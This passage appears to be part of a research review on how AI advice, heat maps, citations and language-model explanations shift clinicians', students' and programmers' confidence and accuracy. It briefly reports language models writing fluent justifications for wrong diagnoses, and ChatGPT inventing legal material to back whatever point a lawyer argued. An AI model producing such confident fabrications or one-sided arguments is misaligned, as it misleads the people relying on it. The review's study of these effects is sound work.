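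The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label didn't significantly affect their accuracy. Their ratings of the advice, which combined trust, agreement and usefulness, correlated at 0.43 with confidence in their diagnoses.

The second experiment in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) added arrows pointing to the abnormality on a randomly chosen half of each participant's eight X-rays. The 223 participants were again radiologists and physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The randomization avoids the order problem in the melanoma study.

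The arrows had no significant effect on confidence in the diagnosis. When the advice was attributed to a radiologist, they raised confidence by an estimated 0.06 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.20). The dermatologists' rise of 3% of the scale's range would be about 0.17 points on this scale, which is within that interval, so the two results may not conflict.

Labeling the advice as coming from an AI may have affected confidence more than the arrows did. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident when the advice had this label, although their accuracy was not significantly higher. In the main analysis, which combined both groups, the label's effect on confidence was smaller and just missed significance (0.19 points, p = .056).

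The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the internal and emergency physicians and by a non-significant 3.4 points among the radiologists. But all the advice was correct, and a diagnosis counted as right whenever the participant accepted the advice. The arrows may have helped participants see the abnormality or just made the advice more persuasive. If the advice had been wrong, making it more persuasive would have lowered accuracy.

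Solomon and colleagues directly compared heat maps with similar images. Each of 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, diagnosed 12 chest X-rays: three without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with a heat map they could open, and three with the four example images. The physicians rated their confidence in their diagnoses from 1 to 10, and the ratings hardly differed across the four conditions.

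When physicians had low confidence, about 30% of their diagnoses were right if they saw the example images, compared with 15% if they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 10% if they saw the heat map. The researchers conclude that example images help unsure doctors. The result could also mean that low confidence had become a weaker sign of error. Both interpretations are based on few answers, since each physician judged only three X-rays in each condition.

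### Trust in the AI on breast and muscle images

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) measured trust in the AI, not confidence in the diagnosis. The same 28 clinicians as in the team's paper on displayed AI confidence judged breast images in sets of ten, first alone and then with increasing amounts of information from the AI.

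| Information from the AI | Change in accuracy, in points | Change in trust (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | (comparison level: 73.6%) | (comparison level: 3.03) |
| + probability of each diagnosis | +0.5 | −0.05 |
| + location of the tumour | −7.3 (p = .005) | +0.06 |
| + areas of high and low confidence | −6.8 (p = .009) | −0.15 (p = .073) |

None of the changes in trust was significant. Accuracy fell when the AI marked the tumour's location, but remained higher than without AI. The markings may have distracted the clinicians or led them to accept wrong diagnoses. But all the clinicians saw the conditions in the same order, so tiredness or harder images in the later sets could also explain the drop.

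Poor explanations can also make experts distrust an AI. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heat maps from an AI that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the maps were too broad and highlighted irrelevant areas. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

### Do explanations help experts catch errors?

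Explanations could be useful even if they left doctors' average confidence unchanged, as long as they made doctors surer when the AI was right and less sure when it was wrong. This would require explanations of right answers to look different from explanations of wrong ones.

Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases and its heat map looks plausible for 90% of its right answers. The table shows how likely the AI's answer is to be right once the doctor has seen the map.

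| Share of wrong answers with a plausible map | Map looks plausible | Map looks implausible |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 85% | 81% | 73% |

The map is a useful check in the first row, but in the second, a plausible map gives a doctor almost no reason to become more confident. If she reacts as she would in the first case, she will be 11 points too confident.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps separate right answers from wrong ones. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities the networks flagged were false alarms. For each flag, the researchers measured how concentrated the heat map was on the chest rather than the rest of the image.

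At the training hospital, this measure separated correct flags from false alarms no better than chance for one network (AUC 0.48) and barely better for the other (0.52). The networks' own confidence separated them better (0.65 and 0.66). In Vietnam, the heat map measure was somewhat informative for the first network (0.62), but that network's confidence was more informative (0.69). Adding the heat map measure to an error detector based on confidence did not meaningfully improve the detector at any site.

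No doctors took part, and the measure is crude. It counts a highlight on the wrong part of a lung as being on the chest, though a radiologist might notice the mistake. But a misplaced highlight doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Where disease was present, the hottest point of the better network's map fell inside the radiologists' outline in only 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single point.

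Solomon and colleagues' experiment shows how doctors performed when the AI was wrong, which the researchers arranged for a third of the X-rays.

| | Physicians' accuracy, AI right | Physicians' accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| With heat map | 65% | 25% |
| With example images | 69% | 27% |

Neither explanation noticeably helped physicians avoid the AI's errors. The advantage of example images when the AI was right is uncertain, because each figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points. Physicians were almost equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong, although their accuracy with AI advice was about 40 points lower when it was wrong. They must therefore have been much more overconfident, or much less underconfident, in those cases.

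The melanoma results don't support the idea that explanations expose errors either. Clinicians agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses 4.8 percentage points more often when they saw explanations, though the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomized study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

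An explanation can lead doctors to reject a correct AI diagnosis. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a tumour that eight readers first called benign and the AI correctly called malignant. Seven of them thought the heat map highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their wrong diagnosis. The researchers chose this case as an example, so it does not show how often this happens, and the readers might have kept their diagnosis without the map.

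Tests on cases where the AI is wrong also depend on good reference answers. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students label 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without an AI that displayed heat maps. Measured against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help. But a panel of one radiologist and two residents found 23 of the X-rays too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant (78.4% to 80.8%). Whether the students appeared to follow the AI too often depended on how the researchers classified the ambiguous X-rays.

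The X-rays in Solomon and colleagues' experiment came from a public collection whose labels were extracted from radiology reports. If the researchers relied on those labels, the AI may have been right in some cases they counted as errors.

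## Written explanations and citations from language models

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain a diagnosis in ordinary prose. Unlike a heat map, a written explanation names the signs and connects them to the diagnosis. A doctor can check each sign, but the explanation can also make a wrong diagnosis sound well founded.

### Why persuasive reasons can be weak evidence

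People often reveal that their case is weak by hesitating or hedging, but an LLM can write fluently in support of almost any answer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), reports experiments in which an image-recognition model diagnosed skin diseases and GPT-4V, an LLM that can also process images, was asked only to explain each diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V still argued for it. The reader saw arguments for only one answer, unlike in a debate, where two advisers argue for opposing answers.

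Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, describe the consequence with a model of how people update their beliefs. For an ideal reader, it amounts to

odds after = odds before · (evidence from the AI's answer) · (evidence from the explanation)

The strength of the evidence an explanation provides is the probability of seeing such a text if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. If the LLM writes equally convincing text in both cases, this ratio is 1 and the explanation should not change the reader's confidence. Khanna and colleagues suppose that readers instead multiply their odds that the answer is right by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily explanations sway the reader. Under this assumption, a convincing explanation raises confidence even when the answer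 is wrong.

Suppose a question has five possible answers, a student gives answer B a 30% chance, and an AI that is right 73% of the time picks B. If the AI's errors are spread evenly over the four wrong answers, it picks B 73% of the time when B is right and 6.75% of the time when another answer is right. The student should multiply her odds of 3 to 7 by the ratio of those rates, 10.8, which makes her 82% confident in B.

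In their experiment with medical students, Khanna and colleagues worked backwards from the students' updates to the accuracy they seemed to attribute to the AI. Applying the averages to this example gives the following confidence in B:

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 82% | 82% |
| Students who saw only the advice | 90% | 84% |
| Students who also saw an explanation | 93% | 87% |

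The students gave the AI too much weight even without explanations. The paper emphasizes that when the AI gave correct advice with an explanation, they treated it as 15.2 points more accurate than it was, but the gap was already 10.9 points without an explanation.

The model's assumption of equal persuasiveness is plausible for prose that an LLM writes to defend a given answer, but less plausible for citations, because readers can check them against the claim.

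### Physicians and lay people judging skin images

Xu and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 623 lay people each decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, each typed in their top three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of various skin conditions. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images each lay person saw and on an average of 9.5 of the 12 each physician saw. Participants rated their confidence with each decision.

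The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of AI output: the diagnosis with a confidence figure, a heat map, three similar images, or a written explanation. They also assigned some participants to answer alone and then again with the AI, and others to answer with the AI's output first and then reconsider with it hidden.

*Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026. The published findings, as summarized in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match those of the preprint.

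Among lay people, written explanations had the largest effects in both directions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| AI output | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence figure | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, compared with the diagnosis alone. If people behaved the same way with other AIs, explanations would improve average accuracy with any AI that was right on more than about 58% of images.

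The quality of the written explanations seemed to matter little. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, poorly rated written explanations still raised lay people's accuracy 11.7 points more than poorly rated heat maps did. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written explanation mentioned that the mole's two halves did not match, a recognized warning sign that a lay reader could see in the photograph.

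Lay people's confidence rose by only 1.5% on average, but when the AI was wrong, written explanations significantly worsened the match between their confidence and their accuracy. In the university's account of the published study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe adds that an LLM's help made lay users more confident in their wrong answers.

The physicians' task was much harder. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Of the four kinds of AI output, only heat maps and written explanations raised their confidence significantly, by an estimated 2.8 and 3.5 points out of 100. That alone does not show that the four kinds had different effects. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were significantly more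 confident with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone.

The physicians' accuracy rose far more than their confidence. With written explanations, accuracy rose by 17.7 points, so net confidence fell by about 14 points. The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 25.8 points with no significant rise in confidence, so it may have reduced overconfidence more. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the diagnosis alone, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance (p = .268).

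### What the correlation of 0.494 means

Xu and colleagues conclude that written explanations improved physicians' calibration. Their evidence is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.084 without AI and 0.494 with written explanations (p = .018 for the difference). Even when the AI was wrong, confidence matched accuracy better with written explanations than with the other kinds of output. The researchers suggest that physicians were wary of the LLM's text, so they thought harder about the case.

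The correlation probably compares physicians with each other, because its p-value of .010 is about what 26 data points would give, whereas one group made hundreds of decisions. If so, physicians who were more confident on average were also right more often, but the correlation does not show whether a given physician was more confident in her right diagnoses than in her wrong ones. She would need that difference in confidence to choose which cases to recheck. With 26 physicians, the estimate is also imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.13 to 0.74.

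A correlation is also unaffected by the overall level of confidence. Suppose three physicians are right on 20%, 30% and 40% of cases and report average confidence of 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation between accuracy and confidence is 1, yet each physician is overconfident by 50 percentage points.

The difficulty of the task may partly explain the very low correlation without AI. An accuracy of 11.5% is between one and two right answers out of 12, so most physicians' scores must have been close together, leaving little variation for confidence to correlate with. Once the AI's advice raised their scores and spread them out, the correlation could rise even if no physician had become better at judging her own answers.

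### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues studied the order of work by counting "deferential" participants, who got cases right only when the AI was right. Showing the AI's output first raised their share among lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not significant after adjusting for other differences between participants. Among physicians, the share rose most in the group given written explanations, by 19 points. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice.

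The evidence for that is weak. If the eight groups of physicians were equal in size, each had about 19 members, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to fewer than four people. The label "deferential" is also imprecise, because it includes physicians who reject the AI's wrong diagnosis but give a different wrong one. The preprint's abstract reports worse outcomes from seeing the AI's answer first when it was wrong, but final accuracy across all cases did not differ significantly between the two orders in either experiment. These results are about decisions, so they don't show whether seeing the AI's answer first also makes people more confident.

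### Medical students became surer of wrong answers

Khanna and colleagues tested 257 medical students in China on choosing the right drug for a patient. Each student worked through 15 cases with five options each, dividing 100 percentage points among them before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the students on an earlier test. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the advice with or without an explanation, and as either a single answer or two answers with percentages. They paid students more for putting higher probabilities on the right answers, under a rule that rewards honest reporting.

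When the AI was right, students who saw explanations put an average of 93.7% on the correct drug, compared with 87.4% for students who didn't. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the average on the correct drug from 14.3% to 9.4%. Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised the overall average by 3.3 points.

The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated each student's probabilities were:

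concentration = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²

Concentration is 0.2 for a student who gives every option 20% and 1 for a student who puts everything on one option. When the AI was wrong, concentration was 0.840 without explanations and 0.886 with them, which is roughly the difference between putting 91% and 94% on one's favourite answer. In these cases, the explanations moved students further from the right answer and also made them surer.

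Competent students who were suitably unsure lost the most from explanations of wrong advice, at 12.4 points. Weak students who were overconfident gained the most overall, at 9.9 points. Good students in doubt often lean towards the right answer, but not firmly enough to resist a persuasive argument against it. Among students whose first choice was right, those who saw wrong advice ended with 35.7% on the correct drug when the advice had no explanation and 21.3% when it had one. Caplin and colleagues found that well-calibrated people gained more from an AI's advice, but the AI in their experiment gave only a probability, with no argument.

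Percentages did not protect students from the effect. Explanations of wrong advice lowered students' performance by 6.6 points when the AI gave percentages and by a non-significant 3.1 points when it gave a single answer. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the explanation resolves the doubt that the percentages raise. Explanations removed much of the benefit of percentages, but not all of it. When the AI was wrong, students who saw both assigned a higher percentage to the correct drug (11.6%) than those who saw a single answer with an explanation (7.3%).

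Explanations from language models may harm novices without helping them. In a randomized trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. When the explanations were misleading, students' confidence did not reliably separate right from wrong answers, which is a failure of discrimination, although the researchers call it a lack of calibration.

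### Step-by-step reasoning and longer text

The form of an explanation can matter as well as its presence. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz.

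| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (p = .001) |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch the LLM's errors. Some of its advantage over a plain diagnosis may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. The advantage shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5 after the researchers adjusted for decision time and text length. The study measured accuracy and whether radiologists followed or overrode the advice, so it does not show whether the reasoning made them more confident.

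The lists of possible diagnoses were the longest texts, at about 209 words, and the radiologists who saw them gained least. Longer texts may still make readers more confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 American adults to read LLMs' answers and explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. These estimates measure participants' confidence in the LLM's answer rather than in their own. But the researchers expected most participants to know too little to answer the multiple-choice questions without the LLM, so for those questions the two kinds of confidence were probably close.

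Participants overestimated how often the LLMs were right when they read the models' usual explanations. The choice of questions may account for part of this. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Participants may have expected the better performance they knew from everyday use.

A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations and the certainty they expressed. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Matching the wording to the model's internal probability for its answer made participants' confidence better calibrated and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025) calls the shortfalls in these two measures the calibration gap and the discrimination gap.

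When a model hedges mainly where it is unsure, readers regain a way to spot a weak case. Many explanations lack such hedges, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

### Citations

A citation can point to text that the LLM did not write, so readers can check the answer against that text. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use such citations. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a multiple-choice question, and shows the passages it used.

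Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether each cited passage supported it, and finally kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the questions on which either the physician's first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
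|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they kept their own right answer only 34.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% otherwise. They did not rate their confidence, so the study measured only reliance. A physician who switched may have been convinced or torn between the two answers.

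Physicians often had good reason to rely on CORA's answer when a citation seemed to support it. Among the disagreements in the table, such answers were right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). When no citation seemed supportive, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 cases (67%), but physicians mostly kept their own answers, so they may have given CORA's too little weight.

Citations also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones across the wider set of questions. Chanda and colleagues took a majority vote among the three physicians who had rated each of 192 questions. The reported percentages imply that about 85% of CORA's right answers had a supportive citation, compared with 46% of its wrong ones. An answer's chance of being right would therefore rise from 87.5% to 93% if it had a supportive citation and fall to 66% if it had none, so a reader who took a supportive citation as proof would still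 be overconfident.

The physicians' initial doubts could explain part of the difference between 34.8% and 92.0%. A physician who is sure of her first answer may read a passage that contradicts it sceptically and keep her answer, while one who is already unsure may find the same passage convincing. The two percentages also come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only share their topic, or contradict them. If physicians also rated their confidence before and after seeing the passages, the experiment could separate the effect of the citation from the effect of that doubt.

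### Why the results differ

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between their two groups to expertise. Wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 15 to 21 points, depending on the kind of output, but hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. In the account from Columbia, Xu argues that experts can test an explanation against what they know, whereas less experienced users can be convinced partly by the explanation itself.

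Another possible explanation is that the physicians' task was difficult. They were right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would be no less accurate, but she might become more confident.

Xu and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who were more often classified as deferential. But when the AI is wrong, people with less knowledge will answer correctly less often even if they ignore it, so more of them will be classified as deferential.

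The physicians who used CORA started out more accurate, but they still abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong. Of the 46 physicians, 33 had at least four years of experience after their specialist training. Expertise may still help, but it did not always protect them from wrong advice that came with citations.

The students in the CORA study and in Khanna and colleagues' experiment all answered before seeing the AI's output, yet many still moved from a right answer towards a wrong one. The order of work therefore cannot by itself explain why these students were misled while Xu and colleagues' physicians apparently were not.

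The findings on confidence may conflict less than they seem, because the studies measured different things. Khanna and colleagues measured how sure the students were, whereas Xu and colleagues measured a correlation, which does not depend on the overall level of confidence. A high correlation among Xu and colleagues' physicians is therefore compatible with the false confidence Khanna and colleagues found among students.

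## Software developers, lawyers and other professionals

Outside medicine, few experiments have asked working professionals how sure they are of each judgment they make with an AI's help. Most of the evidence comes from students, people recruited online and a survey of office workers. As in the clinical studies, people with an AI tend to be surer of their wrong answers as well as their right ones. It is much less clear whether the AI makes them more overconfident.

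### Law-school admission questions

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 American adults 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, appeared beside each question, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. After each answer they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many questions they had got right. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform, not from any particular profession, and only 13 had taken the admission test before.

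Participants averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 among 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study. They thought they had got 16.5 right, an overestimate of 3.5 points that the researchers round up to 4. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, although 55% of participants scored higher than that.

These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the overestimate, because people also overrate themselves without it. The researchers' second study is more useful because it had its own comparison group and both groups could earn a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

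| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Mean confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by the same amount as people without it. Across all answers, mean confidence was about 85 with ChatGPT and 75 without, a difference near the top of the range in the clinical studies, but accuracy was also 18 percentage points higher with ChatGPT. If the slider positions are read as percentages, net confidence was about +18 points with ChatGPT and +27 without it, so the AI group was less overconfident. These levels are rough because the slider's ends were labelled only "unsure" and "certain", but neither measure suggests that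 ChatGPT made overconfidence worse. Only the first study, which took its comparison group from other researchers, fits Koch's interpretation of the experiment as evidence that AI widens the gap between performance and self-assessment.

The researchers in the second study excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked without AI but only 5 of the 250 who had ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly. Removing hasty people mainly from one group could have changed the comparison in either direction.

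In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, calls this effect very striking. But the correlations were only 0.21 and 0.20, so self-rated understanding accounted for about 4% of the differences in overestimation. Participants rated their own understanding, so those who overrated their knowledge of AI may have overrated their test scores for the same reason. Still, nothing in the results suggests that knowing more about AI protects people from overconfidence.

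The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the AI model. If participants had used one that got 19 of the 20 questions right and copied its answers, an estimate of 17 would have been too low.

### Programmers and insecure code

The best-known experiment on programmers is already dated. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) observed 47 people as they wrote short programs in which it was easy to make a security mistake. Two thirds were undergraduates and only 15% wrote code professionally. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to work with Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 to work without AI. Everyone could search the web.

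| Task | Secure solutions with AI | Secure solutions without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

On a fifth task, in the programming language C, security did not differ much between the groups. Participants also rated how secure they thought each of their solutions was, and the average rating was higher in the group with the AI on all five tasks.

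That combination made the study famous, but it rests on small numbers. The 21% in the group without AI is three people. When the researchers controlled for security training, student status and years of programming, the overall difference in security just missed significance (p = .056). They illustrate the false sense of security with the encryption task, where people who wrote insecure solutions rated the security of those solutions 3.5 on average if they had used the AI and 2.0 if they had not. Only two people without AI wrote an insecure solution to that task, so the 2.0 is the average of two ratings.

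Other research from the period found less harm. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that Sandoval and colleagues had programmers write C code, and those with AI suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs. This result is compatible with that of Perry and colleagues' C task. The 2024 paper also cites an industry survey in which 56.4% of software professionals said that AI assistants commonly made insecure suggestions. Many professionals are therefore aware of the general problem, but a developer can still feel sure that a particular suggestion is secure.

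Codex completed short passages of code and was far weaker than current tools, so the security figures are of little use for judging the code that developers produce today. It would take a new experiment to find out how sure professional developers are of such code and how often they are right. The experiment would need to record their confidence in each solution, with and without the AI, and check the solutions for flaws that the developers had not been told to look for.

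### Office workers' accounts of their own checking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and asked each for three examples of that use. Participants said they had engaged in critical thinking, such as checking the output against other sources, in 59% of the 936 usable examples. For each example, they also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in their ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output.

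Each additional point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. If people at one level of confidence had a 60% chance of reporting it, those one point higher would have a 43% chance. By contrast, each additional point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task was associated with 30% higher odds of reporting critical thinking, and each additional point of confidence in one's ability to evaluate the AI's output was associated with 36% higher odds.

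One kind of rating measures belief in one's ability at a kind of task, and the other measures something closer to trust in the AI, so neither measures confidence in a particular answer. The survey also has no reference answers, so it can't show whether the workers who checked less made more mistakes. Perhaps they used the AI for tasks it does well and had good reason to check less. Causation could also be reversed, because people who check carefully find errors and may then lose confidence in the AI. Lee and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that participants sometimes confused needing less effort with thinking less critically.

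The survey suggests that it can be a mistake to treat high self-confidence as a warning sign. A lawyer who is sure of her legal knowledge may check an AI's draft closely because she expects to find mistakes. A lawyer who doubts her knowledge may accept the draft, as some participants did when they lacked confidence in their grammar or their ability to write legal letters. Confidence in one's own skill can therefore lead to more checking, while confidence in the finished document can lead to less.

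It is hard to find published trials that recorded how confident lawyers, auditors, forensic examiners, intelligence analysts or forecasters were in each judgment with and without AI. Results on the Law School Admission Test don't fill this gap for lawyers, because the test requires reasoning from a short passage, whereas a lawyer has to know which statutes and cases apply. For now, any claim that AI makes these professionals overconfident is an extrapolation from other groups.

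### Mistaking the tool's knowledge for one's own

People may become overconfident with AI because they credit themselves with what the tool supplied. A novice who hands in an expert-looking report may conclude that she understands its subject. Koch argues more generally that people judge their competence by the quality of their output, which AI improves much faster than it improves their understanding. He notes that the direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks and needs replication in areas such as coding and workplace decisions.

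The first study by Fernandes and colleagues allows a partial test, because participants estimated three scores both before and after the 20 questions.

| Score out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Participant without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (the earlier study's participants) |

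Participants' estimate of what they could do without ChatGPT didn't change, though it should have risen if they had mistaken ChatGPT's reasoning for their own. Their estimate of ChatGPT, which was already too high, did rise. (A few people must have given impossible answers above 20, since the reported spread is too wide otherwise, but groups of participants without that problem gave similar averages.) Participants seem to have known that the tool was doing much of the work, and to have overestimated their joint score mainly because they overestimated the tool. This fits their behaviour, since about three quarters of their messages to ChatGPT were mostly copies of the question, and 59% of participants described relying on it heavily.

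Evidence from education suggests that people do take credit for the tool's knowledge. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted AI tutor did 48% better during practice than a comparison group but 17% worse on a later exam without the tutor. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the students did not recognize this decline. They apparently mistook the tutor's answers for their own skill.

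Feedback may at least reduce the loss of skill. Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test alone. Some of those who practised with an AI assistant were told how often they had asked it for complete answers and what that meant for their learning. This feedback halved the odds that they would ask for complete answers and raised their odds of success on the test by about 50%. These results concern what people learned, not how accurately they judged it.

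People may also take the ease of producing an answer as a sign that it is right, much as longer explanations made readers surer of a language model's answers. The best direct evidence on ease is about people's estimates of time rather than correctness. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on small tasks such as sums, summaries and factual questions. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Their predictions were nearly right for working alone (99 seconds predicted, 94 actual) but far too low for working with AI (43 seconds predicted, 86 actual).

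As in the admission test experiment, people mainly misjudged the AI rather than their own ability. A lawyer who overrates her own knowledge will be found out when she has to argue without the AI, but one who overrates the AI may judge her own ability accurately and still file a brief with an error in it.

### Errors that surface and errors that stay hidden

Programming seems to protect well against overconfidence, because broken code often fails as soon as someone runs it. One worker in Lee and colleagues' survey checked an AI-written web application by making sure it ran without errors and then watching how it behaved. A lawyer in the same survey asked ChatGPT for laws relevant to a case and found that it invented material to support whatever point he was making, so he had to verify its answers by hand. Of the 319 participants, 58 described obstacles to inspecting an AI's output, such as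 not knowing enough about the subject.

But running a program reveals only some kinds of error. One participant in Perry and colleagues' experiment asked the AI for code to sign a message. The code failed because a line was missing. The participant used the error message to find and fix the problem, wrote tests, saw the code pass them and submitted it. The tests gave the participant a reason to feel sure of the code, but none of them tested security, and the code was insecure.

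The encryption task shows how misleading this kind of reassurance can be. Of the 11 people without AI whose code encrypted and decrypted correctly, only one had an insecure solution. Of the 22 people with the AI whose code worked, 12 had insecure solutions. Without AI, working code was a fairly good sign that the programmer had avoided serious security mistakes, perhaps because anyone who could get it to work also knew something about encryption. With the AI, people could get working code without that knowledge, so a programmer who still took working code as evidence of security would have been more likely to be wrong. The numbers are small, but the same thing could happen wherever professionals use a quality that is easy to check to judge one that is hard to check, such as when they judge the soundness of a legal argument by how well it is written.

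Quick feedback can also fail when it leaves out the comparison people need. In Yu and colleagues' third study, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more inclined than those who had done them alone to think that AI would be faster on the next tasks. They also chose AI for 44.5% of those later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the other group. They had experienced how long the work took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it. Professional developers can make the same mistake. The paper cites a trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI slowed them down by 19%, contrary to expectations.

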